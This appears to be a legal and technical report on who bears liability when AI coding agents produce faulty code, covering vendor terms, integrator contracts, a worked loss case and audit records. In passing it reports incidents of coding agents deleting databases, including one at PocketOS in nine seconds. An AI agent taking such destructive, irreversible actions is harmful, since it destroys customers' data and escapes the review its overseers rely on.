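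The documentation warranty is the most useful performance promise in the table. If Cursor's documentation described a block on destructive commands and the block failed, a customer with the Master Services Agreement could argue that Anysphere had broken that promise. A customer on the ordinary Terms of Service could not, because those terms include no warranties. Even under the Master Services Agreement, the customer would recover at most a year's fees unless it proved gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anysphere also excludes liability for lost data, which was PocketOS's most immediate loss.

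A documentation warranty covers the tool but not the quality of each piece of code it writes. An agent can work exactly as its manual describes and still write a faulty migration.

The agreement also protects some companies that the customer never dealt with. Anysphere disclaims warranties on behalf of the companies whose models Cursor uses, but gives only its own affiliates, including SpaceXAI, the right to enforce the agreement's protections. It is therefore unclear whether an outside model provider could rely on that disclaimer if a Cursor customer sued it directly.

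Standard terms can also change during a project. Anthropic can normally revise its terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, and Anysphere must give at least 30 days' notice of most changes it considers material. An integrator that has promised its client the same quality for three years can't assume that its supplier's terms will stay the same for that long.

### Why copyright protection does not pay for an outage

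The indemnities in the table protect customers when a third party claims a right in the service or the code. In the worked case, the client is complaining about damaged records, so the indemnity would pay nothing towards the $10m, even though all three suppliers exempt their indemnities from the cap.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's warning to businesses that buy AI agents, makes a similar point. Agents often harm third parties through wrong orders, misleading information or unfair decisions about job applicants. Standard indemnities do not normally cover those acts, so the customer has no clear way to recover what it pays the people affected. The firm also cites a coding agent deleting a database as a loss that many contracts exclude.

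Customers can lose indemnity even in a copyright dispute. OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if anyone changed the output or used it with other companies' products, and integrators do one or both with nearly all the code they deliver. Read literally, the exclusion applies even if the change had nothing to do with the alleged copying. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from the change or combination. Anysphere uses a similar test, so its customers should be less likely to lose protection through ordinary editing.

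OpenAI also warns that code from its tools, including its coding agent Codex, may be subject to third-party licences, such as open-source ones. An integrator therefore still has to check for such licences, even though OpenAI's terms allow it to own the code.

### From suggestions to actions

A duty to check output made sense when a tool suggested a few lines and a programmer decided whether to use them, but an agent may run its own commands. In its consumer terms, Anthropic calls the service's responses "Outputs" and the things it does on the user's behalf "Actions", "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". The user is responsible for all Actions and agrees not to rely on them "without independently confirming their accuracy".

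That advice is sensible for a script awaiting review, but it is hard to follow when an agent does damage before anyone can confirm anything, as at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

Anthropic's business terms define outputs as "responses generated by the Services to Inputs" and make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. They do not define "Actions", but a command from an agent probably counts as an output. The customer must evaluate outputs before using them, but could reasonably argue that this duty does not fit an agent that writes and runs a command without leaving time for review. That argument would gain the customer little, because the "as is" clause and the liability cap would still apply.

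Anysphere's and OpenAI's terms deal with agents more directly. Anysphere's terms cover "Auto-Code Execution", a feature that runs generated code without human review. A customer that turns it on accepts all the risks, including "system outages, software defects, data loss, and security vulnerabilities". OpenAI makes users responsible for the actions of its agents, which it calls dots, and of related features. Users must also supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. ConductAtlas dates this change in OpenAI's terms to about 30 September 2026.

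Treude argues that terms of service treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent decided for itself, and that contracts written for closely supervised assistants have not kept up with agents. The clauses from Anysphere and OpenAI weaken the second claim, because both companies wrote rules specifically for automated action and still left the risk with the customer.

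Anysphere's approach usefully ties the risk to a setting the customer chooses. In the worked case, the integrator reviewed the migration before accepting it, so the clause on automatic execution would not apply. The provider would instead rely on the ordinary duty to evaluate output.

### Whether the disclaimers are fair

Suppliers have good reasons to limit what they promise. A model provider asked for a migration script may not know whether the script will run on ten test records or a company's entire customer database. Business customers often want the supplier to look at less of their work, and OpenAI promises to use their content only for limited purposes such as providing the service and preventing abuse.

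The customer also chooses what an agent may access. OpenAI's clause on agents starts with that choice, then makes users responsible for the result. The choice only partly settles responsibility, because a customer may not know how much access it is granting. PocketOS, for example, did not know how much its own token allowed.

Price is another argument for the limits. Anysphere and Anthropic both state in their terms for smaller users that they would not offer the service without these limits. The integrator pays $100,000 a year, so covering one $10m loss would take a year's fees from 100 such customers.

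But a provider setting its prices also has to consider how often such losses happen. If one customer in 1,000 had a failure like the worked case each year, paying 5% of each loss would cost the provider an average of $500 per customer, or 0.5% of the fee. Paying the full $10m each time would cost an average of $10,000, or 10% of the fee. This failure rate is invented, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. A stronger argument for caps is that one faulty model update could affect thousands of customers in the same week, which would make an average a poor guide to what the provider might owe.

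Clifford Chance argues that customers bear the consequences of agents they cannot fully control or understand. The supplier controls much of how an agent behaves within the permissions the customer sets. Yet many contracts give the customer no right to stop the agent while it is working, see its logs or get the supplier's help with an investigation. The customer may then have to explain the agent's behaviour to a regulator or court without the information needed to do so.

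National Law Review's *AI Vendor Liability Squeeze* (2025) similarly argues that employers may be held responsible for discrimination by hiring algorithms they cannot audit. It reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their liability and only 17% promise compliance with regulations. These figures are weak evidence about coding tools because they cover AI vendors in general and the article does not name the study they come from.

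Clifford Chance's argument about inspection is less convincing when the customer can check the code. In the worked case, the integrator could not inspect the model, but it could read the migration script and test it on a copy of the database. Those checks would probably have been more useful than auditing the model. The argument is stronger when an agent acts without review or the customer relies on a safeguard inside the tool, because the supplier is then much better placed to find the fault.

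Anthropic already indemnifies customers against claims about its models' training data, which they have no practical way to check. Similar reasoning would support a supplier's promise to pay when an advertised safeguard fails, though the losses might be harder to predict.

### Negotiating better terms

OpenAI, Anthropic and Anysphere do not promise in these standard contracts that generated code will work. Businesses get some better terms than consumers, such as documentation warranties from OpenAI and Anysphere. OpenAI also lifts its exclusion of consequential loss if it breaks its security commitments, but its liability cap still applies.

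Clifford Chance thinks customers that pay substantial sums can often negotiate better terms, including specific warranties, wider indemnities, higher liability caps and rights to audit the system. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not have that option. The firm expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows, as they did when businesses moved to online software. However, the firm advises on such contracts, and it gives no example of a coding-tool supplier that has agreed to these terms.

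The standard contracts leave room for negotiated terms. Anysphere gives a customer's order form priority over the Master Services Agreement, and Anthropic allows changes that both sides sign. Companies usually keep signed deals confidential, so the published contracts cannot show how often customers get better terms.

A higher cap may not help a customer that can negotiate only one change. If the integrator in the worked case negotiated a cap of five times its annual fees, the limit would be $500,000, which equals the provider's share of the loss. But the integrator would still have to show that the provider had broken a promise or was otherwise liable, and lost profit would remain excluded unless the parties changed that clause too.

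## How integrator and managed-services contracts divide the risk

The terms of AI coding tools leave most of the risk of faulty code with the integrator. The client's contract with the integrator determines how much of that risk the client takes on. The client's contract with the managed-services firm covers failures in running the software. The parties usually negotiate both contracts, so the provisions vary more than a tool vendor's standard terms.

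### One lead supplier or separate contracts

A client can hire one lead supplier that is responsible for the whole service, including its subcontractors' work. If the integrator in the worked case had that role, it would hire the managed-services firm itself, and the client would have one company to claim against. The client would not have to prove how much of the damage came from the faulty script and how much from the untested backups.

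The weak point is the lead supplier's contracts with its subcontractors. Clients often require flow-down terms, clauses the lead supplier must copy into its subcontracts, such as a right for the client to audit the subcontractor. SCL's *Outsourcing Contracts and AI* (2026), an article by lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright on contracts under English law, doubts that this will work for AI. Suppliers depend on large model and cloud providers and have little leverage over them, so they may pass the providers' terms on to the client. The lead supplier is then responsible for everything except the services whose terms it could not negotiate. The article suggests that contracts may come to treat AI subcontractors separately and give the client little say over them, as contracts in regulated industries such as finance already do for some subcontractors.

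Separate contracts let the client choose each supplier and claim against it directly. But each supplier promises only its own part of the work, and the client has to notice any work that no contract covers. In the worked case, the integrator's contract could cover the migration and the managed-services firm's contract could cover making backups, with neither requiring anyone to test that the backups restore. After a failure, each supplier can defend itself by blaming the other.

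The choice between separate contracts and a single lead supplier affects how much money the client can recover. In the worked case, the integrator's liability is capped at $3m and the managed-services firm's at $1.2m, so under separate contracts the client could recover up to $4.2m in total. From a lead supplier with the integrator's cap, it could recover at most $3m, unless it negotiated a higher cap in return for giving one firm all the work.

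The client can also contract directly with the AI supplier, as Mayer Brown's guide assumes, which can help the client keep its data inside its own systems. But the integrator can then argue that the client is responsible for the tool, and the client would have to pursue the supplier itself under a contract in which the supplier promises very little.

### Assist, deliver and shared deals

The integrator's liability also depends on what it promised to achieve. Mayer Brown groups integration contracts into "assist", "deliver" and "shared" deals.

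In an assist deal, the integrator works at the client's direction, usually charges for its time and does not commit to an outcome. This suits early design work, when nobody knows exactly what to build, but the client bears the cost of delays and overruns. If the worked case were an assist deal, the integrator would argue that it sold an engineer's time and never promised a successful migration. It might still be liable for a careless review, but carelessness is harder to prove than a missed specification.

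A deliver deal sets a fixed fee or a price for each milestone. The integrator pays for extra work if the contract defines the result clearly. If the integrator had promised to transfer every existing record intact, the client would only need to show that the migration had damaged some of them. The integrator will charge more for taking this risk, especially if it has to commit before examining the client's systems. Mayer Brown also warns that integrators have an incentive to understate the scope and price to win the contract and then sell extra work later, while clients have an incentive to ask for more at the same price.

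In a shared deal, the client and the integrator split gains or cost overruns. In Mayer Brown's example, each second saved in a business process is worth $100 a month to the client, and the integrator receives $50 of that for an agreed period. The parties have to agree on a starting point, how to measure progress, and which events would reset the target. Bonuses for early delivery need particular care. In the worked case, one would have given the integrator a reason to welcome the client's decision to skip the staging test. The client could reduce that incentive by paying the bonus only after the software had run without serious faults for some months.

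All three structures mainly determine who pays to finish the project. Under a deliver deal, the integrator may have to correct the migration without charge. Whether the integrator also pays for the client's lost profit depends on the exclusions and the liability cap, which could be the same in any of the three. A project can also combine structures. If the client and integrator designed the migration under an assist deal and built it under a deliver deal, they might disagree over which phase produced the fault.

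### Liability follows control

Mayer Brown's principle that risk should follow control gives the parties a starting point for dividing liability. If the client insists on an AI provider against the integrator's advice, the integrator will want relief from liability for failures caused by that choice. If the integrator chooses the tools, configures the agents and designs the workflow, the client will expect it to accept liability for failures, at least those that reasonable design or monitoring could have prevented.

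In a September 2026 post, *AI Deliverables and Liability*, the law firm Morgan Lewis applies a similar principle to work that a supplier produces with AI. It separates the risk of producing a deliverable from the risk of using it. The supplier remains responsible for meeting the specification, using approved tools and testing its work, as it would be if people had written the code. The client is responsible for the data and instructions it supplies, for later modifications, and for uses outside the agreed purpose.

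Morgan Lewis gives the example of a software module that contains a security vulnerability. The supplier is liable if the vulnerability was in the code it tested and delivered. The client bears the risk if it deploys the code in an untested environment or changes it without retesting. The firm presents this as a compromise between making the supplier liable for every consequence, including those of decisions it could not control, and allowing a blanket disclaimer, which would leave the client with risks from a working method it did not choose.

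The compromise assumes two parties, but a delivery chain has more. Suppose the managed-services firm edits the integrator's migration script to make it run faster, and the client insists on using it that night. If the script would have damaged the records even without the edit, the integrator would be responsible for the faulty code under both law firms' principles.

If the edit introduced the fault, the integrator can call it a later modification, which Morgan Lewis assigns to the client. That is fair to the integrator, but the client did not make the edit either. The client has to recover its loss from the managed-services firm, which it can do only if their contract makes the firm responsible for its own changes. A third possibility is that each firm's code worked by itself and the two failed only when combined. Each firm then controlled half of the cause, and neither principle determines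 how to divide the loss.

The client's haste is also hard to judge. Morgan Lewis would count deployment without testing against the client. Mayer Brown refers to the party with both the right and the practical ability to make a decision, and a client that sets the date may not understand what a missing test would have caught. If a supplier explained the danger and the client went ahead anyway, the client should bear much more of the loss.

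Small differences in a clause's wording can matter more than the principle behind it. Morgan Lewis recommends excluding the supplier's liability where a claim results from the client's failure to carry out an agreed safeguard. In the worked case, the integrator could argue that it owes nothing because the staging test was such a safeguard, even though the client had only 20% of the fault. If the clause instead reduced liability only to the extent that the client's failure caused the loss, the integrator would still pay for its own share.

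### Clauses that apply before a failure

Services contracts can deal with many of these problems in advance. *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) advises both sides to write AI risk into the clauses on liability and service levels instead of adding a generic disclaimer. Mayer Brown (2026) had suggested in February that contracts for AI agents should borrow from business process outsourcing, which already has standard terms for services performed by people.

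Those terms need some changes for AI systems. An outsourcing client can often ask the supplier to replace an employee or supervise its staff more closely, but SCL notes that neither step would improve an AI system that works by itself. People may still decide which AI-written code to accept, though, so replacing a careless reviewer or giving a good one more time could prevent a faulty merge even if the coding agent stayed the same.

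Mayer Brown suggests letting the integrator choose among tools listed in the contract, tools the client has approved for its own use, and tools that meet the client's security, privacy and performance requirements. The integrator would need permission to use any other tool, and the contract would state how using one without permission affects the integrator's liability.

Approval can also weaken the client's position, because integrators like to describe their choice of tool as a recommendation that the client accepted. The client can guard against this in the contract by approving a tool for security and data use while leaving the integrator responsible for the code. The client should also ask whether the integrator benefits from the choice. In its April 2026 results announcement, *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*, the Indian IT services company Infosys describes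 a collaboration with Anthropic and quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that Infosys developers already use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Such alliances can bring expertise, but Mayer Brown advises clients to check whether an alliance influences the integrator's recommendation.

A tool's behavior can change after approval because the provider may replace the underlying model during the project. Mayer Brown recommends that both parties review material changes to model versions, prompts and permissions. For a coding agent, the contract could require the integrator to repeat an agreed set of tests before using a new model on the client's software.

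**Acceptance tests.** An AI agent can respond differently to the same task, so one successful test is weak evidence that it will work reliably. Mayer Brown suggests testing the agent on an agreed set of tasks, with minimum standards for accuracy and speed. An agent that fails on 1% of tasks still has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 independent tests. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the parties would need about 300 passes in a row on tasks that resemble the real work.

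This method suits an agent that keeps working after delivery, such as one the managed-services firm uses to respond to alerts. A finished migration script is easier to test because it should do the same thing each time it runs on the same data. For the client in the worked case, one complete trial of the script on a copy of the database would have been more useful than hundreds of tests of the agent that wrote it.

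A contract that requires "human review" without naming the reviewer can lead to disputes. The integrator may mean that the client will check the code before using it, and the client may assume that the integrator has already done so. The parties therefore need to agree who reviews which changes, what the reviewer must see and whether the reviewer can stop a deployment. Mayer Brown adds that review is not always desirable, because some security tools have to respond too quickly for a person to approve each action.

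SCL notes that a supplier's willingness to warrant the accuracy of AI output may depend on whether a person makes the final decision or the system acts alone. A supplier could argue that a human decision justifies a weaker warranty, but this is reasonable only if the person can properly check the output. A client that agrees to review thousands of lines of code on the night of a release may take on the risk without gaining much protection.

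**Client dependencies.** Suppliers rely on the client to provide access, data, decisions and staff for testing. Contracts often excuse a supplier's breach if the client caused it by failing to do its part, which SCL calls a "relief event" or "excusing cause". Mayer Brown would make this relief conditional on the integrator promptly notifying the client of the problem, explaining its effect, limiting the damage where commercially reasonable and continuing with the work it can still do. The integrator would also have to show that the client's failure caused the missed commitment.

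In the worked case, the integrator would have a strong argument for relief from part of the loss if it had warned the client in writing about skipping the staging test, but a much weaker one if it had silently accepted the client's decision or suggested it to save time. The managed-services firm's position is different, because the client's decision did not prevent it from testing the backups.

### Clauses that apply after a failure

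Outsourcing contracts commonly require a supplier to investigate the root cause of a breach, then plan and carry out a correction. SCL warns that this may be impossible when an AI system is opaque, and that the supplier may refuse to share details it considers proprietary. This objection is stronger for a live AI service than for AI-written code, because engineers can fix the faulty instruction in the migration script and test the fix without knowing why the model wrote that instruction.

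The larger difficulty may be that the integrator has a financial interest in the result of its own analysis. If that analysis determines whether the integrator owes $1.65m, the client has good reason to want a joint investigation or an outside expert. The contract can require the integrator to restore the service before the parties argue about payment.

**Cooperation between suppliers.** The integrator and the managed-services firm may have no contract with each other, so the client has to put matching duties in both its contracts. Each firm would agree to share relevant records, attend joint investigations and help with repairs even if it believes the other caused the failure. Mayer Brown recommends rights to agent logs, prompts and model versions, with those rights continuing for a time after the contract ends. The client may still be unable to get help from the model provider because of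 the missing rights Clifford Chance describes.

A service credit is a reduction in the supplier's fee when it misses a service level, such as promised uptime. Credits are easy to claim because the client does not need to prove its loss, but they are usually small compared with the harm from a long outage. If the managed-services firm's $1.2m cap equals a year of fees, its monthly fee is $100,000, and a 10% credit would be worth $10,000. Clients should check whether the contract makes credits the only remedy for an outage. In the worked case, that wording could replace a $750,000 payment with a $10,000 credit.

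Contracts often apply a general liability cap to most claims and a higher one, sometimes called a super cap, to named risks. Morgan Lewis would keep ordinary defects in AI-written work under the general cap, with correction or repeat performance as the first remedy. It would allow separate or higher caps for risks such as infringement, confidentiality, data protection and regulatory violations. Correcting or repeating the work would help little in the worked case, because a corrected script cannot by itself recover the records that the original damaged.

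The parties can also dispute whether a failure is an ordinary defect or a named risk. The client could describe damage to its customers' records as a data protection failure and claim under the higher cap, while the integrator would call it a coding error. SCL suggests that contracts may start to include super caps for breaches arising from a supplier's use of AI. These would favour the client, but they could give it an odd incentive to prove that an AI model, rather than an engineer, wrote the faulty line.

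### What buyers and suppliers agreed in 2026

Services contracts between private companies are usually confidential, so the most detailed public example comes from government. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, spent much of 2026 revising a contract clause on large language models. Its drafts show how hard it is to make one contractor responsible for a whole AI supply chain.

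The law firm Jenner & Block explains in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* that the March draft made the contractor responsible for every AI service provider in its supply chain, including companies that were not its subcontractors. In June, GSA divided the providers into four roles, each with its own duties. The firm thought contractors would still have to secure compliance from companies with which they might have no contract. In August, the Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, told GSA that the duties GSA wanted passed down to developers of open-weight models were unworkable (PSC, 2026). Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model, often without negotiating with its developer.

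GSA released the final clause in the autumn, effective 19 October. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the agency removed the four roles and now defines a subcontractor as a supplier that handles government data in connection with the contract. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) recounts that Bruce Andrews of the AI chipmaker Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data". This differs from making liability follow control, because a model provider may greatly influence an agent's mistakes without ever receiving the agency's data.

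The prime contractor, which signs with the government, remains responsible for implementing the clause. It must use its best efforts to vet AI subcontractors and report material violations within 72 hours. It has seven days to report certain changes to the model, such as reduced safeguards or degraded performance. Will also reports that GSA capped the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order.

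According to Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service between the contractor and the government. But the contractor may have accepted the model provider's standard terms in its own purchase. Unless the provider agrees to matching duties, the contractor must meet the government's requirements while relying on weaker promises from the provider.

The clause applies when the government buys an AI system, but normally not when a contractor uses AI only in its internal work. An integrator that used a coding agent to write an ordinary payroll system for an agency would therefore probably fall outside it. The contracting officer can extend the clause to internal tools, and the case would be less clear if the agent worked directly on the agency's records. Even so, the clause is much better evidence of how the government buys chatbots than of how it divides liability for software that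 AI helped to write.

Private clients had considerable bargaining power in 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* quotes Jimit Arora, chief executive of the research firm Everest Group, describing "a desperate market for the service providers". The article also reports that contract prices increasingly depend on performance outcomes. HFS Research's *AI drives IT contract renegotiations within 24 months as pricing models shift* describes clients reopening unexpired contracts to get savings from AI, with the greatest pressure on contracts worth more than $50m a year.

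These reports are about price. A supplier paid for results can lose its fee or bonus when the software fails, but that does not make it liable for the client's lost profit. Clients with enough bargaining power to renegotiate the price could also have asked for better liability terms, but neither report gives an example of one that did.

Cognizant (2026), the annual filing of a large American IT services supplier, warns investors that many of the company's contracts tie payment to performance, and that failures of new technology, including generative AI, could lead to cost overruns and financial penalties. If an alliance partner's technology fails, Cognizant may have to pay for a replacement itself. The filing also warns that clients may use indemnity clauses to claim losses from security incidents. Such warnings cover what might happen, so they are evidence of the risks Cognizant sees, not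 of the terms it agreed for AI-written code.

ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026) lists disclosure of AI use, audit rights and incident response among the clauses becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for AI's false statements among those still in dispute. If that is right, clients were finding it easier to get information about AI than a promise to pay when it failed. ThoughtRiver sells tools for reviewing contracts, and its list covers commercial contracts generally, so it is only a rough, indirect guide to software delivery.

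Smaller clients may simply receive a supplier's standard documents. Methodology IT's *Service Attachment for Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), for example, forms one agreement with a master contract, an order and separate schedules for the firm's own services and third-party services. A client has to read these documents together to find out who is responsible for a third-party model.

### What the contracts pay in the worked case

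The client in the worked case has separate contracts with the integrator and the managed-services firm. Both exclude liability for lost profit, which removes $7m of the $10m loss and leaves $3m in repair and refund costs. The integrator has accepted liability for its tools, so it takes on the model provider's 5% of the fault as well as its own 50%. It pays 55% of $3m, or $1.65m. The managed-services firm pays 25%, or $0.75m.

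The client recovers $2.4m and bears the other $7.6m, which is 76% of the loss, although it was 20% at fault. This assumes each supplier pays only for the share of fault it has accepted. Joint and several liability, which lets an injured party collect the whole loss from any one of those liable, could change who pays.

The table shows how the result would change with different contracts. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

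| Contract terms | Integrator pays client | Managed-services firm pays client | Client bears |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original terms | 1.65 | 0.75 | 7.60 |
| Integrator does not answer for its tools | 1.50 | 0.75 | 7.75 |
| Both caps doubled, lost profit still excluded | 1.65 | 0.75 | 7.60 |
| Lost profit included, original caps | 3.00 | 1.20 | 5.80 |
| Lost profit included, both caps doubled | 5.50 | 2.40 | 2.10 |
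| Integrator as lead supplier, lost profit excluded | 2.40 | 0 | 7.60 |
| Integrator as lead supplier, lost profit included | 3.00 | 0 | 7.00 |

Removing the exclusion for lost profit would increase the client's recovery by $1.8m, even with the original caps. Doubling the caps but keeping the exclusion would not help the client, because neither supplier's payment reaches its existing cap. A client that could win only one of these changes should therefore negotiate the exclusion. It might ask the integrator to cover a fixed amount of lost profit, which would be easier for the integrator to price than an open-ended promise.

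Hiring the integrator as lead supplier would simplify the client's claim but would not increase the payment under the original exclusion. If the contract covered lost profit, the client would recover less with a lead supplier because it could claim only up to the integrator's $3m cap. The managed-services firm would still owe the integrator money under its subcontract, but the client could not also claim up to that firm's cap.

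The client may not recover even the $2.4m. The suppliers might argue that refunds to the client's customers are consequential losses, or that the client didn't run an agreed test. If the contracts also exclude liability for lost data, the suppliers could argue that they don't have to pay to rebuild the records.

The integrator then has to seek the coding agent's share of its payment from the model provider. Assume that $40,000 of the $100,000 the integrator pays the provider each year is for this project, and that the provider caps its liability at the project's annual fees. The provider's 5% share of the $3m is $150,000, so the integrator can recover at most $40,000 and has to bear the other $110,000. Under the provider's "as is" terms, it may recover nothing.

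That gap is small compared with the $1.5m the integrator owes for its own mistake. It would grow if agents worked with less supervision and courts or negotiators assigned more of the fault to the provider. If the provider had 30% of the fault and the integrator 25%, the integrator would still pay the client $1.65m, but $900,000 of that would be for the provider's share, and the integrator could recover no more than $40,000 of it.

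## What records show about who wrote, checked and deployed the code

The payments in the worked case rest on assumed percentages of fault. In a real dispute, the companies would have to prove who did what, mostly from records their software creates automatically. Several companies hold those records and delete them at different times. Engineers designed most of these records to coordinate work, so the records often lack information a lawyer would want.

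### The trail one change leaves

When the integrator's engineer gives the coding agent a task, the tool normally logs the prompt, the files the agent opens and the commands it runs. This log may be stored only on the tool vendor's servers or the engineer's laptop, and the client may have no right to see it.

The agent then saves its script as a commit, a recorded set of changes with an author, a date and a message. The commit preserves the exact text, so the companies should not have to argue about what the faulty instruction was. The author's name is weaker evidence, because git takes it from a setting the user can change. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake, but it identifies only the key that signed the commit and doesn't establish who wrote the text.

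*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of coding tools' documentation and terms, found that the tools also credit their work in different ways. GitHub's Copilot agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code adds a label naming the model as co-author, but users can switch the label off. Cursor's cloud agents sign their commits, which shows that the commits came from Cursor but not whether a person or the agent was the author. An investigator who searched only for commits with an AI author would find Copilot's work but could miss Claude Code's.

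A merge approval shows that somebody with the right account accepted the change. GitHub's audit log, which records activity across an organisation, keeps review entries for 180 days, but those entries do not distinguish an approval from a comment or show what the reviewer examined. An engineer who reads a script carefully but merges it without submitting a review leaves no evidence of having read it.

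A pull request's page normally shows who approved it for as long as the repository, the store of code and its history, exists. Farrag and Saber are therefore probably too pessimistic in concluding that, seven months after a merge, the published records could not show who had endorsed the change. But the page does not show whether the approver read the code.

| Record | Usual holder | How long it lasts | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
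|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and agent log | Coding-tool vendor or integrator | Depends on the tool and its settings | The task, the files opened and the commands run | Why the model chose those commands |
| Commit | Owner of the repository | As long as the repository's history | The exact change and the name attached to it | Who or what composed it |
| Co-author label | Owner of the repository | As long as the commit | That a person or tool declared AI help | That unlabelled code is human work |
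| Review | Code-hosting platform | 180 days in GitHub's audit log, usually longer on the pull request page | That an account submitted a review | What the reviewer read or understood |
| Merge approval | Code-hosting platform | As for a review; the merge itself stays in the repository | Which account accepted the change, and when | That anybody tested it |
| Build provenance | Firm that runs the build system | As long as that firm keeps it | Which source code and steps produced the software | That the source code was sound |
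| Deployment log | Managed-services firm | Depends on the firm's settings | What ran on the live system, when and under which account | Whether running it was a reasonable decision |
| Model version | Model provider or coding-tool vendor, sometimes also the commit | Depends on where the tool records it | Which model the tool named | Which settings and instructions surrounded the model |

AI records have limited importance in the worked case, because only the model provider's 5% share of the fault depends mainly on how the agent came to write the defect. The client's 20% depends on the email or ticket in which it waived the staging test, and on any warning it received. The managed-services firm's 25% depends on whether it can produce the result of a restore test, though a missing result is not conclusive unless the firm normally records such tests.

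### Where terms and products disagree

Treude compared the terms of coding tools and suggested connecting responsibility to specific events in programmers' work. Farrag and Saber did this using 121 archived items, 107 of them distinct documents. They covered four tools (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), the controls that code-hosting platforms apply to changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

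The study follows a change through nine events: assigning the task, planning, writing the change, opening a pull request, running checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. At each event it looks for up to five things, which it calls dimensions:

- authority, meaning who may act
- execution, meaning who acted and under what identity
- verification, meaning who must check and whether the product enforces the check
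- consequence, meaning whether the terms make the provider or the user responsible
- record, meaning what evidence remains

Farrag made the original classifications. A second coder, who had not seen them, repeated 25 decisions about how the products enforce checks and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 on whether a product compels a check and 0.75 on whether a person or an agent performs it. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions, and their confidence intervals start at 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned the same control. The second coder could not find the quoted rule in the archive, and it was missing because the page's web address had returned an error.

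Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion before relying on it. Cursor also offers a product that scores the risk of a pull request and can approve it if the score is below a limit the customer has set. The two are legally compatible, since a customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it. But the documented record of an approval doesn't show whether a person or the product judged the change. If the integrator in the worked case had used this product with a high limit, there could be a merge approval for a migration nobody had read.

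GitHub's documentation describes an agent that writes commits and opens pull requests but cannot approve or merge its own pull requests. GitHub's terms describe only a feature that returns output. Individual users must review, test and validate that output. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched that cover business customers with volume licences, but they did not collect the Microsoft terms to which GitHub's agreement refers, and other law may still impose the duty. The lack of this duty in GitHub's documents would do little to help an integrator in a dispute with its client, because the integrator's duty to deliver sound code comes from its contract with that client.

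The study's main finding is that no documented record shows that the customer carried out its duty to check, at any of the nine events for any of the four tools. This affects the integrator more than the provider. The provider can argue that the integrator either checked the script and missed the fault or failed to check it, and both possibilities help the provider's case. An integrator that reviewed the script carefully needs evidence of that review to defend itself against the client, but the tools do not create it.

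Of 18 controls the study classified, 15 stop work until a check takes place, but the vendors say customers can turn on, turn off or sometimes bypass 13 of those. An investigator would therefore also need to know which controls the integrator had switched on when the engineer merged the migration.

Farrag and Saber read what companies publish but did not observe what programmers do. A team may keep test reports and review notes that no vendor's documentation mentions. They also made eight claims that something was missing from the documentation, and later readers refuted five. The main finding survived those readers' checks, but it did not go through the study's formal test for such claims, and Farrag and Saber advise weighing it against the record of refuted claims. It is safest to treat it as not yet refuted. The products also keep changing. On 1 September 2026, about two weeks after Farrag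 and Saber collected their documents, GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer approve pull requests.

Farrag and Saber cite a study by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 pull requests written by AI agents. Of those that were merged, 15.4% had explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5% had no visible interaction. Someone may still have read the code in the second group, because reading it leaves no record.

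### Why replaying a failure is hard

Engineers usually investigate a failure by trying to reproduce it. But in the worked case, the live records are damaged and the backups do not restore, so the investigators may not have the original data they need to rerun the migration.

Repeating the agent's work is harder still, because a language model normally chooses its text partly at random. If the agent would write this fault in 5% of attempts, ten replays would have a 60% chance of producing no faulty script, so ten clean results from the provider would prove very little. A faulty result would show that the agent can make the mistake, but not whether the engineer's instructions contributed to it.

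The service may also have changed since the agent wrote the script. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes in the software around the models.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, to make responses faster. It reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction telling the model to keep text short. It removed the instruction four days later, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

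Customers could see the effort setting, and Anthropic had announced that change inside the product. But customers had no ready way to see the memory bug or the effect of the new instruction. A co-author label naming Opus 4.6 would not have revealed the bug, because the label would have been the same before, during and after it. A company using Opus 4.6 directly through Anthropic's API did not have these problems.

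Anthropic itself took more than a week to find the cause of the memory bug. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a "corner case", but Willison (2026), a programmer who had 11 such sessions open when the report came out, probably spent more time in them than in new ones.

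An integrator can prepare for this by saving the tool's version and settings as well as the model's name. Anthropic released the memory fix in version 2.1.101, so a session log with a version number and timestamps would show whether the bug could have affected a particular script. The log would not prove that the bug caused the fault, since the agent might have made the same mistake without it. Anthropic has promised to test changes to its instructions more broadly and to make releases more gradual. This should reduce such problems, but an integrator investigating one would still need a dated list of the provider's changes to compare with its own logs.

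### Labels and human sign-off

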